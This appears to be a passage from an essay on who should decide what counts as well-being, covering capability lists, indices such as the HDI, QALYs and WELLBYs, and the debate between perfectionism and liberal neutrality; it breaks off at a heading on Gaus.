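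In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) refuses to give a "fixed and final" list of capabilities. He argues that measuring poverty, for instance, may need a different list from assessing human rights, and that our understanding of which capabilities matter can improve. He thinks people should choose and weigh capabilities through public discussion in each context.

Nussbaum's and Sen's views are closer than they first appear. She calls her list tentative and revisable, and expects each society to specify the items for itself, while Sen accepts lists made for particular purposes. They still disagree about whether a theorist can say in advance what every just society must guarantee. Suppose a village agrees, after a long discussion in which the women defer to the men, that girls do not need to go to school. Nussbaum can say that the village has denied the girls something they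 are owed. Sen could object that the discussion was not free or informed enough, but he would then need to say what a good discussion requires.

### Who should write the list?

The philosopher Rutger Claassen makes a similar point in *Making Capability Lists* (2011). He calls Nussbaum's position philosophical and Sen's democratic, and argues that the democratic position also needs philosophy. A fair process requires a theory of democracy, including an account of what participants need to take part as equals. A capability theorist would include things like education, access to information and physical safety. So a supporter of the democratic position has to choose some capabilities before the democratic process begins, even though that process is supposed to choose them.

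Claassen also denies that philosophers who write lists are trying to bypass democracy. He compares them to citizens who offer a proposal that others are free to reject. Philosophers who offer their lists this way avoid Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, because they claim no right to impose them. Claassen adds that philosophers who base their lists on public debates and surveys may, ironically, attract more political criticism for it. This makes some sense, because if a philosopher claims to report what the public thinks, people can reasonably ask why the public is not speaking for itself.

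Claassen's argument shows that democrats need a short list of what people require to take part in decisions, but not that they need all ten of Nussbaum's items. Citizens can debate without much opportunity to play or to live alongside other species. A later handbook chapter, *Selecting a List*, argues that any capability theory must separate basic capabilities from others, but that Sen's public deliberation and Nussbaum's idea of flourishing are only two of many ways to do so.

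In *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, Byskov (2017) considers the division between the two camps counterproductive. He thinks that philosophers overestimate how much theory the task needs, and that democrats could learn from the problems philosophers raise. He has since proposed a method in which theorists draw up one list, the public draws up another, and the two sides discuss the differences until they agree. The public can correct a theorist's ignorance of local life, and theorists can point out when a list reflects some people's habit of deferring to others. But Byskov accepts that they may not agree. If the theorists still put health first and the residents still put the river first, the council, which has money for only one project, has no agreed list to guide its choice.

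## How have governments and agencies decided what to count?

Statistics offices and health services have to publish figures and spend their budgets without waiting for theorists and the public to agree on what matters, so somebody must choose what to count and how much weight to give each thing. Bache and Scott (2017), in *Politics and Wellbeing*, cite an estimate of more than 160 new frameworks for measuring well-being by 2014. In some cases experts chose the weights, and in others website users, patients or very poor households had a say.

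### The Human Development Index

The UN Development Programme has published the Human Development Index since 1990. The economist Mahbub ul Haq led its design, with advice from Sen and others, and wanted a single number simple enough to compete with GDP. The index gives each country three scores, which normally lie between 0 and 1:

- Health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)
- Education = the average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (adults' average years of schooling / 15)
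- Income = (ln(income per head) − ln(100)) / (ln(75,000) − ln(100))

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, which makes an extra dollar count for less as income rises. The index is the cube root of the product of the scores:

HDI = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

Until 2010, the Human Development Index was the simple average of a country's scores for health, education and income. The formula adopted that year makes it harder for a country to offset a very low score in one area with high scores in the others.

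The three scores have equal weight, but the value the index gives to an extra year of life depends on a country's life expectancy and income. In a country with a life expectancy of 55 and an income of $1,000 per head, one more year raises the index as much as an extra $68 of income per head. In a country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $60,000, it is equivalent to about $6,500. These values also depend on the ends of the scales. If the designers had put the bottom of the health scale at 40 years instead of 20, the extra year in the poorer country would be equivalent to $166.

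The economist Martin Ravallion criticised these trade-offs in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). He calculated that the 2010 formula valued an extra year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents of annual income per head, because Zimbabwe's income was very close to the bottom of the scale. The designers have since lowered the bottom of the income scale from $163 to $100, which makes such extreme cases rarer but does not remove the basic problem. If the poor country in the example lost a year of life expectancy while its income grew by 8%, its index would rise slightly. Ravallion thought that few users would realise this, and wanted the designers to state the trade-offs openly.

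A defender could reply that the index measures people's opportunities and does not put a price on life. An extra dollar expands a poor person's opportunities much more than a rich person's, so it should take fewer dollars to match a year of life in a poor country. This explains why the dollar value of a year differs between countries, but it does not show that 8% more income makes up for a year of life. An index with fixed weights is easy to check and compare across countries, and the Human Development Index has helped draw attention to health and schooling. But the people whose lives it describes had no say in the weights, and even its designers may not have intended all the trade-offs the weights imply.

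### Letting users set the weights

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took the opposite approach in its Better Life Index, launched in 2011. The index covers 11 topics, including housing, income, health, safety and life satisfaction. Visitors to the website give each topic a weight from 0 to 5 and see how countries compare under those weights, so the OECD doesn't have to say which country is best.

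Many visitors have also shared their weights. In 2018, the OECD's Carlotta Balestra, Romina Boarini and Elena Tosetto analysed answers from nearly 130,000 users and found that health, education and life satisfaction generally mattered most to them. Men gave more weight to income than women did, and older users gave more weight to health and safety. The users had chosen to visit a website about well-being statistics, so they probably don't represent their countries. People with the worst housing or schooling may not have visited it as often as others.

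The Better Life Index lets visitors set their own weights, which leaves their disagreements unresolved. This works for a website, where one visitor's weights don't affect anyone else's results. But a finance minister dividing a budget needs a single set of weights, so she would have to choose one visitor's or combine everyone's. Users also can't add topics, so someone who thinks a good life depends mainly on faith can't give faith any weight.

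### The UK's public consultation

In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics asked the public what it should count. Its consultation, "What matters to you?", ran from November 2010 to April 2011 and drew about 34,000 responses, along with comments from 175 events around the country. The office then chose about 40 measures across ten areas, such as health, relationships and personal finance.

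The public had less influence than these numbers suggest. *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2022) describes research by Susan Oman on how the office used the responses. People could tick boxes next to categories that experts had already chosen, or write in their own words what well-being meant to them. Oman found that the office almost entirely overlooked the written answers in favour of the ticked boxes. The office also added four questions about life satisfaction, happiness, anxiety and whether life feels worthwhile to a large national survey in April 2011, the month the consultation closed, so it must have chosen them without waiting for the consultation's results.

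Still, the consultation made the framework broader than a single happiness score, and the list of indicators has changed since. By July 2026 the UK was tracking 59 indicators, according to a United Nations timeline (2026). The COVID-19 pandemic had led officials to pay more attention to inequality, including unpaid care work and the gender pay gap. A dashboard this long can include things that matter to only some people, but because it has no overall weights, officials and ministers can emphasise whichever indicators suit them.

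### The United Nations in late 2026

The expert group that proposed 31 indicators to the UN had 14 members, most of them economists or statisticians, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz. It consulted widely, but the members made the final selection. They preferred indicators that many countries already collected using agreed methods, and took almost half of them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This made the list practical but favoured things statisticians had already decided to measure. An earlier commission, which Stiglitz chaired and which reported to the French president in 2009, acknowledged a similar limit. Bache and Scott note that it restricted itself to areas where its members had expertise and data were available.

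The United Nations group considered two headline measures. The first would adjust household income per head for inequality, lowering it in countries with more inequality than a fixed reference level and raising it in countries with less. The second would make the same adjustment, then lower the result if a country fell short on things like health or air quality. People's own preferences would determine how much each shortfall counted, but the group found that researchers had usable estimates for only some of these things, such as life expectancy.

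The group also looked at other ways to set weights. Statistical techniques can derive them from the data, for example by giving more weight to indicators that rise and fall together. But we can't infer how much health or income matters from whether they move together, so these techniques still involve a value judgment that is harder to see. Experts or members of the public can also discuss the weights openly. This makes the judgments explicit, but the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers frame the questions.

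Governments have taken over the discussion, but they have not settled it either. Spain invited comments in July 2026 and received more than 160. The paper that followed in September reported that some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and some wanted a single index. Talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, who planned to hold consultations and then negotiate a General Assembly resolution. In late 2026 the UN had a detailed proposal, but its members had not yet adopted a common measure. According to the research institute IISD, George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme noted that some people had hoped the experts would propose a single index, and suggested that one could develop later.

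### From expert panels to public surveys

Health researchers must set weights to work out which diseases do the most harm. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how many years of healthy life people lose to each disease and injury. It multiplies the years people live in poor health by a "disability weight", then adds the years lost to early death. The weight ranges from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as being dead. If 1,000 people live for a year with a condition weighted 0.2, the study counts 200 lost years.

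In the 1990s, small panels of health professionals set these weights. One question they considered was how many people with a given condition would have to gain a year of life to match a year gained by 1,000 healthy people. Critics thought this question treated disabled people's lives as less worth saving, and doubted that a few professionals could represent the views of people worldwide.

Joshua Salomon and colleagues replaced the panels with public surveys in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people answered online. The surveys described two imaginary people in everyday language and asked which was healthier. If nearly everyone picks the same person, the two conditions probably differ greatly in severity, while an even split suggests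 they are close. The researchers used these answers to rank 220 health states and estimate the distances between them. They fixed the two ends of the scale with other questions, which compared the benefits of different health programmes.

Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues took this as strong evidence that people in different cultures judge the severity of illness in much the same way. That is more agreement than we might expect given the disputes about what makes a good life, but the question was narrower. Someone could agree that a deaf person is less healthy than a person with mild asthma and still think that deafness harms a person's life less.

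This narrower question also changed the weights. The panels had given blindness a weight of about 0.6, but the surveys gave it 0.195. For every 1,000 blind people, the study now counted about 195 lost years each year instead of 600, although nothing had changed for those people. Infertility also got a very low weight, which makes sense if the question is whether someone is healthy, but would be a poor estimate of how much infertility can matter to a couple who want children.

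Wording had a large effect too. The 2012 description of complete hearing loss included little more than the fact that the person could not hear, and the condition's weight was 0.033. For a later round of surveys, researchers added that the person had difficulty communicating, which often caused worry or loneliness, and the weight rose to 0.215. Surveying tens of thousands of people reduces each respondent's influence, but the people who write the descriptions still strongly influence the answers.

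### Patients or the public

Health services that decide which treatments to fund often use a related measure, the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health counts as less. To find out how much less, researchers can use the time trade-off method. They might ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain condition. If someone answers seven, a year with the condition counts as 0.7 for that person.

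People who have a condition often rate life with it higher than people who only imagine it. Suppose the public values life with some condition at 0.5, while patients value it at 0.8. The choice between these values affects two kinds of treatment in opposite ways.

| | QALYs gained, public's value | QALYs gained, patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Curing a patient who will live for ten years | 5 | 2 |
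| Giving an uncured patient ten more years of life | 5 | 8 |

If the cure costs £100,000, that is £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) using the public's values and £50,000 using the patients'. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should pay for, would normally consider £50,000 too high. Using patients' values can therefore make it harder for them to get a cure, but easier to get treatment that keeps them alive.

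NICE relies on patients to describe their own health on a standard questionnaire called EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. It then uses a survey of the general public to assign a value to each description. For decades these values came from interviews with about 3,000 British adults in 1993. In Sweden, the agency that decides which medicines to subsidise has instead preferred values from people who have the condition.

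The argument for asking the public is that taxpayers fund the service, any of them might need it, and they have no special reason to favour one disease over another. The argument for asking patients is that they know what the condition is like. Members of the public may imagine the shock of losing a leg and forget how much people can learn to do afterwards. But patients' values can also be misleading, because they may reflect adaptive preferences. A survey score of 0.8 doesn't show whether a patient has found new things to enjoy or no longer expects much.

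Telling members of the public how patients' lives go before asking them for a value could correct some of their mistakes, but the organisers would also influence the result by choosing which patients' stories to tell. NICE's compromise seems a reasonable way to share out public money, but its values do not measure how good patients' lives are for the patients themselves.

### Asking people who receive aid

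GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes. For years it relied mainly on the judgment of its own staff, who had little in common with the people the charities served. In 2019 it commissioned the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people in low-income households in Kenya and Ghana.

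The interviewers asked what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. They also asked people to choose between imagined programmes for their community, such as one that would save a life and one that would give cash to poor families. Both kinds of question rely on hypothetical choices, as the American trade-off studies did, but they can give very different answers. Someone with almost no money can't pay much even to stay alive, so the first question may make survival seem less important than it is. The second avoids this problem, but some people chose to save the life however much cash the other programme offered, and an analyst can't turn that answer into an exact trade-off.

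Overall, the respondents placed more value on saving lives, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell had. They also valued saving young children more than GiveWell's staff had. This made charities that prevent deaths look better compared with charities that give people cash.

In its 2020 update, GiveWell combined three sources of values, giving 60% of the weight to a survey of its donors, 30% to the survey of households in Kenya and Ghana, and 10% to its staff. On the resulting scale, preventing the death of a child under five from malaria was worth about 117 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. A programme that saved one such child would therefore rank above an equally expensive one that doubled 100 people's consumption for a year. If the value had been 80, the order would have been reversed.

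The survey gave very poor people some influence over decisions about their own lives, which is rare in aid. But raising the households' figure by 10 points would have raised the combined value by only 3, while the same change in the donors' figure would have raised it by 6. Donors have a claim to decide how to spend their own money, but that isn't evidence that they know better what is good for a family in Ghana. If the aim is to do what recipients themselves regard as good for them, as pragmatic subjectivists think it should be, a 30% weight for the households looks low. GiveWell could reply that the questions were difficult and that one survey should not settle so much, though this would also be a reason to run more surveys.

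### The case for happiness as government's goal

Some economists think governments should replace these separate scales with a single one. Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark and colleagues argued in *A happy choice* (2020) that well-being should be the goal of government, and that officials should measure it by life satisfaction until researchers find something better. According to Fabian and colleagues, these economists want governments to keep a list of how much each policy affects life satisfaction, based on the best available studies. Officials would rank all possible policies by how much happiness they produce per pound and fund those at the top.

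The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance includes a version of this calculation. Its unit is the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The guidance values a WELLBY at about £13,000. Suppose a befriending scheme raises the life satisfaction of 200 lonely people by half a point for two years. It produces 200 WELLBYs, valued at about £2.6 million, so on this test it is worth funding if it costs less than that.

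This approach would let a prime minister compare a hospital with a school, which a health measure such as the QALY can't do. It also lets respondents decide how much each part of life matters, so faith can count for a religious person without counting for her neighbour. Measuring results can also protect people from well-meant mistakes. Fabian and colleagues mention "scared straight", an American programme that many believed would frighten young offenders away from crime. A randomised trial found that it made them more likely to offend, and the programme was a waste of money on almost any view of a good life.

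But if people weigh things differently, the same score may mean different things. In one study that Fabian and colleagues cite, Americans and Dutch people rated their satisfaction with their finances differently. The difference disappeared when researchers used short descriptions of imaginary people to put both groups' answers on a common standard. Adding up scores assumes that people use the scale in the same way, an interpersonal comparison that the survey itself doesn't justify.

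### The charge of technocracy

Singh and Alexandrova (2020), in *Happiness economics as technocracy*, reject three assumptions they find in Frijters and colleagues' proposal: that policy should rest on facts about what raises or lowers overall happiness, that experts at the centre should run it, and that only people who don't value happiness could credibly object. They argue that research and policy on well-being should allow for several values, adapt to local circumstances and involve the public.

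They are right about the third assumption. A member of the valley's council could care a great deal about happiness and still object to an official in the capital defining it. On the other two, Frijters and colleagues have a partial defence. They would keep elections, and they describe life satisfaction as a provisional measure. Voters could also use a published list of policies and their effects to hold ministers to account. But the proposal leaves the choice of a better measure to scientific argument, and studies alone can't show whether satisfaction matters more than, say, being able to keep faith with one's ancestors.

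Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and public policy*, adds that making happiness an official target would give governments an incentive to manipulate the figures and citizens less reason to answer honestly. Using a survey to set budgets could therefore make it less accurate. If the council promised its next project to the least satisfied village, for instance, a fairly contented villager might report 4 instead of 7.

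Stutzer also argues that people's well-being depends on how decisions are made as well as on their results. He and Bruno Frey had found that Swiss people reported higher life satisfaction in regions where citizens could vote directly on more issues. The difference was smaller among foreigners, who lived under the same policies but could not vote. Later researchers found that much of the pattern could reflect cultural differences between French-speaking and German-speaking regions, so the evidence is not conclusive. Still, residents might reasonably prefer a road they voted for to the same road chosen by an official who calculated that they would like it. Stutzer wants well-being research to help citizens diagnose problems and compare institutions, while they and their representatives make the decisions.

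A supporter of happiness as the goal might answer that if people value having a say, their satisfaction scores will reflect it, and the government can take that into account. But the government would then let people take part only as long as doing so raised their scores, and people who believe they have a right to a say would find that an odd reason for granting it.

Fabian and Pykett (2021), in *Be Happy*, compare well-being policy with nudges, such as putting fruit before cake in a cafeteria. Defenders of nudges can say that nudges help people get what they want on reflection. A policy that directly aims to improve people's state of mind can't easily rely on that defence, because the government has chosen the goal. Fabian and Pykett suggest "boosts" instead, which openly teach people psychological skills to use for their own purposes. For example, a school could teach pupils to deal with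 anxious thoughts without deciding how calm they ought to be. Boosts are less presumptuous, but they help only with problems that people can solve by changing how they think or act, so someone who is anxious because she can't pay her rent would need money more.

### Designing measures with the people concerned

Fabian and colleagues want citizens to help choose the measures. They distinguish this from consultation, in which experts write the questions and decide what to do with the answers. In "coproduction", citizens, the staff who deliver services, and academics work as equals. Citizens know what they value and how their community works, staff know what is practical, and academics know whether a measure is consistent and reliable.

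They describe a process with four steps. A broad survey identifies the issues people care about, and a small working group then discusses them in depth. Other people with a stake in the group's results comment on them at a workshop, and a second broad survey checks whether the wider population agrees. The last two steps matter because a working group may not be typical of the people it is supposed to speak for.

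This kind of work has found things that a standard questionnaire would miss. Indigenous groups who worked with the researchers Mandy Yap and Eunice Yu mentioned the quality of recent fishing at local water holes. Staff at the British charity Turn2us warned that a long questionnaire would put off people in urgent need of help. In the same project, a woman in financial hardship questioned the use of life satisfaction scales. She said that when she accepted the idea that men should be in charge, she thought domestic abuse was normal and not something to be dissatisfied about.

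Her example is good evidence against relying on satisfaction scores, but it also points to a risk in coproduction. If she had joined a working group during those years, she might not have asked it to measure safety at home. Fabian and colleagues treat citizens' views as open to question and expect people to change their minds as they learn from each other. That might have helped her if others in the group had recognised the abuse and she had felt free to speak about it. But the result may then depend partly on who takes part and who is most persuasive.

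Local groups can also be selfish. In many rich countries, well-organised residents block new housing that would benefit people who have not yet moved in. Organisations can also use participation to make decisions they have already taken look legitimate. Fabian and colleagues think that good rules and open records can reduce these dangers, but accept that coproduction is slow and expensive. They recommend it mainly for decisions that matter greatly to the people affected, or where individual and collective interests conflict. They think it is easiest to run locally, while central experts have the advantage in areas such as defence and national statistics.

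The greatest loss is comparability. If one valley measures fishing and another measures loneliness, a government can't tell which of them needs money more. Fabian and colleagues suggest building a national index from the bottom up. Communities would first make their own lists, then larger regions would look for values that many of the lists share, until there was one list for the country. That list would have a better claim to represent the public than one written by a committee in the capital. But because each step would keep only the values that many places share, the national list would probably include health and income but leave out the ceremonies at the river.

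## May a state promote a disputed view of the good life?

Suppose most members of the valley's council believe that people who take part in the river ceremonies live better lives. The council could build a meeting house by the water, pay the musicians and cut the price of the ceremonial meal. But some residents think the ceremonies are a waste of time, and others think they offend against their own religion. Perfectionists hold that a state may promote good ways of living because they are good, even if some citizens disagree. Defenders of neutrality hold that a state should not act on the ground that one conception of the good is better than another.

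A neutral policy may affect people unequally. A ban on noise at night is harder on drummers than on monks, but a council can adopt it so that people can sleep, without taking a view on how they should live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes several versions of the neutrality principle. One forbids a state to aim at promoting the good unless a social consensus supports it, which would let a state promote a religion that nearly everyone followed. Another forbids officials to give reasons that appeal to conceptions of the good about which people reasonably disagree, but would let them promote one religion on the ground that religious unity keeps the peace. Some defenders of neutrality therefore also forbid a state to pursue neutral goals by favouring one permissible conception of the good over others.

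### Rawls's argument

The most influential argument for neutrality comes from Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*. It has four steps.

1. People who live under free institutions will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life. Rawls calls this "the fact of reasonable pluralism" and regards it as a normal result of freedom.
2. Much of this disagreement does not come from stupidity or selfishness. Rawls explains it by the "burdens of judgment", which are difficulties that even careful people face. Evidence is complex and conflicting, and people can weigh the same considerations differently. Concepts are vague in hard cases. People's experience of life affects how they judge. There are often strong considerations on both sides, and no society can make room for every value.
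3. Citizens are free and equal, they share political power, and most of them enter their society by birth and leave it by death. When they use that power over each other, they should offer terms that they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens.
4. Nobody can expect all reasonable citizens to accept a disputed religion or philosophy. Citizens should therefore settle basic political questions by reasons that all of them could accept.

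Rawls mentions Michael Servetus, whom Calvin wanted to burn at the stake. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but nobody could expect him, as a free and equal citizen, to accept them.

Public reason, the kind of reasoning that step 4 requires, draws on political values such as equal liberty and equality of opportunity, and on facts that are not in serious dispute. Rawls applies it mainly to judges, officials and candidates for office, and asks voters to think as if they were legislators. People may bring their religion into political debate if they also give public reasons in due course. The duty to use public reason is moral, not legal, and it does not cover what people say in churches, universities or the press.

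Rawls hopes that citizens will reach an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own view. One person might support religious freedom because she thinks God wants only sincere worship, and another because persecution causes misery. Rawls expects citizens to hold a family of liberal views that differ on some details of justice but all give priority to basic rights and require that everyone have the means to use them.

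The first two steps are plausible, but the third does not follow from them without a moral premise. A person could accept that her opponents are careful and sincere and still think she may outvote them because she is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, many defenders supply this premise by appealing to respect. Charles Larmore, for example, argues that if we make people obey a rule only by threatening them, we treat them as mere means.

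It is also hard to decide who counts as reasonable. If everyone does, racists can block a law against discrimination. If only people with sound values and good judgment do, the agreement is between imaginary people, and Raz asks why we should not appeal to what is true instead. Defenders can answer that public reason was never meant to replace real consent, but the more demanding their definition of "reasonable" is, the less comfort it gives to those it excludes.

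Rawls applied public reason only to the constitution and to matters of basic justice, such as rights and the distribution of income. On other questions, he thought people could vote according to their whole view of life, so he might have let the valley vote on whether to pay the musicians. But the boundary is unclear, because almost any public spending affects the distribution of resources. Other philosophers, including Larmore and Jonathan Quong, apply similar requirements much more widely.

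### Raz's case for perfectionism

Raz starts from autonomy, a value that most liberals share. It means roughly that people should shape their own lives, and he thinks this requires an adequate range of valuable options. If a young woman in the valley can choose only between begging and smuggling, it helps her to add nursing or caring for the river, but not a third bad option. Raz concludes that the state has a duty to help provide valuable options. Some depend on shared practices that may die out without support, and he thinks strict neutrality would threaten "many cherished aspects of our culture".

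Raz is a value pluralist, so his perfectionism does not involve a single official way of life. The philosopher Steven Wall has suggested a limited principle of neutrality that perfectionists could accept: a state that promotes the good should be neutral between two ideals if both have followers in the society and reason cannot rank them. The state could still favour either ideal over a worthless way of life.

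Raz would allow the state to use coercion only to prevent harm, which in his version includes harm to the person coerced. Promoting valuable activities usually calls for gentler methods. If the council fined people who missed the ceremonies, it would use a threat to take away the option of staying at home, whereas a subsidy for the meal would leave people free to stay at home without a penalty. Subsidies may also work better. Some philosophers argue that an activity improves a person's life only if that person values it. If so, someone who attends just to avoid a fine gains nothing, while someone who comes for the cheap meal might learn to value the ceremony.

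However, subsidies usually come from taxes, which people have to pay, rather than from voluntary sources such as a lottery. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* accepts that tax-funded support is indirectly coercive and argues that its benefits to citizens can justify the coercion.

### Are subsidies manipulative or paternalistic?

Quong argues that subsidies are manipulative even if they are not directly coercive. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, explains that this argument relies on Nozick's account of manipulation. On this account, you manipulate someone if you deliberately change their situation to get them to make a choice they would not otherwise have made, and they would have preferred the situation as it was.

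Suppose the ceremonial meal costs £20, and one household stays away because the meal is worth only £8 to them. The council then taxes every household £10 and uses the money to cut the price to £5, which it can afford if two households in three attend. The household now goes, because the meal is worth £3 more to them than they pay for it. But they have also paid £10 in tax, so they are £7 worse off and would rather the council had left them alone. A household that would have paid £20 anyway now pays £15 in total, so it has no reason to complain. The charge of manipulation is therefore stronger for some taxpayers than for others.

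Raz can reply that the household had no right to keep the £10. If people owe each other the conditions of autonomy, the tax collects what they owe. Billingham points out that this reply works only if valuable options would be missing without the subsidy. Quong questions whether they would be, since people who value the ceremonies can pay for them if everyone already has a fair share of resources. Someone who thinks the state must step in is probably assuming that citizens will choose badly, and Quong considers that assumption paternalistic and insulting to adults.

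Quong allows an exception for public goods, which markets provide too little of even when everyone chooses sensibly. Suppose protecting the river would cost £9,000 and is worth £50 to each of 300 residents, or £15,000 in total. Each resident would be sensible to let the others pay, since nobody can keep a neighbour from enjoying a clean river. A tax of £30 each would leave them all better off, and the council could introduce it without thinking anyone foolish. Quong thinks such cases are rare among the policies that perfectionists usually propose, such as support for galleries and theatres. The case for the tax also depends on how much the residents themselves value the river. If most thought it worth nothing, the council would have to rely on its own belief that they were wrong, and Quong's objection would apply.

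Dworkin objected to perfectionism on similar grounds. He accepted that other people's ideas about how to live will always influence us, but thought this influence should come from the free choices of millions of people rather than from political majorities. The philosopher George Sher replies that governments cannot avoid shaping what people want, since every law makes some ways of life easier or harder. He thinks people are no less autonomous if the government does this on purpose. He may be right about autonomy, but people can also object to what a deliberate policy implies about them. A government that offers a grant to draw people from the tavern to the river expresses an opinion about drinking, which it does not do by building a road that happens to make the tavern easier to reach.

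### Nussbaum's charge of subordination

Nussbaum (2017), in *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político (Parte II)*, a translation of a 2011 article, argues that a state can make people second-class citizens by endorsing an ideal they reject. Suppose a state builds its institutions on Raz's ideal of autonomy, which many religious people do not accept. Even if the state tolerates them, it declares every day that a view incompatible with theirs is the right one, and it may try to convert them. Nussbaum calls this expressive subordination, which means publicly ranking some people below others. She compares it to an established church, which she thinks wrongs citizens of other faiths even when they are free to worship.

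Nussbaum also thinks Rawls was too strict about which views deserve this protection. He expected a reasonable doctrine to be more or less consistent, among other things. She points out that belief in astrology might fail this test, and so might the Christian doctrine of the Trinity, which many believers value partly because it humbles human reason. She considers citizens reasonable if they respect others as equals, however they arrived at their beliefs. The state may still condemn a doctrine that supports slavery.

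Perfectionists reply that respecting people is different from respecting their opinions. People can change their minds, and a state that explains why it supports an activity treats them as able to judge its reasons. Nussbaum agrees that we owe respect to people rather than to their opinions, but thinks their deepest beliefs are so much a part of their search for meaning that a government cannot disparage those beliefs without disparaging the people who hold them. This is convincing for religion but less so for tastes, since a resident who hates opera probably does not feel that a grant to the opera house lowers his standing.

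Another reply is that if we respect people because they can respond to reasons, it seems odd to give the same protection to beliefs they formed without using this ability. Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, argues that political liberals were therefore right to include standards of good reasoning in their definition of reasonableness. But if the standards are high, many ordinary views will fail them, and the state will be free to disfavour those views. Nussbaum's looser definition supports a much broader neutrality but has less to do with people's ability to reason.

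Her charge is strongest against a state that makes a disputed ideal its official foundation or condemns a religion. It is weaker against a council that supports the ceremonies along with a chess club and a choir, because supporting one good activity does not imply that others are bad. Perfectionists also point out that states often act as if some citizens are mistaken. A government that enforces a disputed tax law implies that opponents of the tax are wrong about justice, but few people think this insults them. If the state may take sides about justice, defenders of neutrality need to explain why it may not take sides about the good.

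### The asymmetry objection

The burdens of judgment seem to apply to justice as much as to the good. Careful people disagree about abortion, inheritance and how much the rich should pay in tax. If reasonable disagreement makes it wrong for a state to promote a view of the good, it seems equally wrong to enforce a view of justice. Philosophers call this the asymmetry objection.

Quong does not think neutrality can be defended by saying that people disagree less about justice than about the good life. He notes that few people dispute that heavy drinking is bad for people, while many disagree about abortion. He argues instead that the two kinds of dispute differ in structure. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (Fowler and Stemplowska, 2014) explains his distinction with two of his examples.

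In Quong's first example, Mike thinks recreational drug use is wrong because God forbids it. Sara, an atheist, thinks nothing can be wrong unless it affects other people. Quong calls their disagreement foundational because they share no premise that could settle it. In his second example, Sara and Tony disagree about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Sara appeals to equality of opportunity and Tony to religious freedom. Quong calls this disagreement justificatory because each accepts that the other's value matters, but they differ about its scope or weight.

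If Tony's side wins a fair vote, Sara can see that the law rests on a value she holds, even though she thinks it is the wrong law. Mike could not offer her a justification based on a value she holds. Quong claims that disagreements about justice between reasonable people are always justificatory, because he defines reasonable people as those who accept that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation. He thinks disagreements about the good are almost always foundational, or could easily become so. On this view, the state may act on disputed views of justice but not on disputed views of the good.

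Fowler and Stemplowska ask how much people must share for a disagreement to count as justificatory. Suppose Alice thinks employees have a right to privacy at work, and Rob sees no value in it. If sharing the basic values of freedom, equality and fairness is enough, their disagreement is justificatory. But if Alice wins the vote, the law will rest on something Rob thinks worthless, so his position is no better than Sara's would be if Mike won. People who share those basic values but disagree about religion could just as well agree to settle their religious disagreement by a vote. If people must instead accept every value the other side appeals to, many ordinary disputes about justice are foundational.

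A disagreement about weights can also be as deep as one about values. Most people on both sides of the abortion debate probably see some value in a woman's control of her body and some in the life of the foetus. They differ mainly about which matters more, and many of them have few deeper disagreements. Disagreements about the good life can be about weights too. People in the American trade-off studies mostly valued the same things but weighed them differently. If sharing values and differing about weights is enough to make a policy acceptable to those who lose the vote, many policies that promote a view of the good would be acceptable. Quong could answer that the researchers did not ask people why they valued things, and that people with the same priorities may have very different reasons for them.

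The philosopher Joseph Chan compares John, who is wise and musical and has a loving family and good friends, with Mark, who spends all his time chasing the pleasures of drugs. Chan thinks no reasonable person would deny that John's life is more worthwhile. Quong replies that people would agree for different reasons, a utilitarian because John is happier and a Muslim because the Quran forbids drugs. But in Rawls's overlapping consensus, people also accept freedom and equality on different religious and philosophical grounds. It is hard to see why agreement about the good life must rest on shared grounds if agreement about justice need not.

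Quong might say that disputes about justice are at least disputes about how to interpret shared principles. Fowler and Stemplowska answer with an example from American constitutional law. All judges accept the First Amendment, but they disagree about whether burning a flag counts as speech. Some interpret the text as literally as possible, while others interpret it using the best moral principles. A strict literalist considers the moral arguments irrelevant, not just weak, so the two sides accept the same text without agreeing on what counts as a good reason.

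*A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* goes further, arguing that people can reasonably reject the commitment to reciprocity itself. Quong can define such people as unreasonable, but Billingham describes a perfectionist who similarly counts citizens as reasonable only if they also accept certain judgments about the good, for instance that Mark's life is a poor one. Laws based on those judgments would then be acceptable to all "reasonable" citizens. Billingham finds nothing in Quong's arguments to show why Quong's definition is better.

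Neutralists might reply that society needs common rules about justice, whereas everyone can follow their own view of the good. Society does need common rules about violence and property, but many liberals think justice also requires the state to provide schooling and medical care, which people can arrange privately. The asymmetry objection therefore seems to succeed against any argument for neutrality that rests on disagreement alone. It does not refute Nussbaum's argument, which depends on how public rankings affect people's standing, but defenders of that argument must show that being overruled about the good is more demeaning than being overruled about justice.

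### Gaus's alternative

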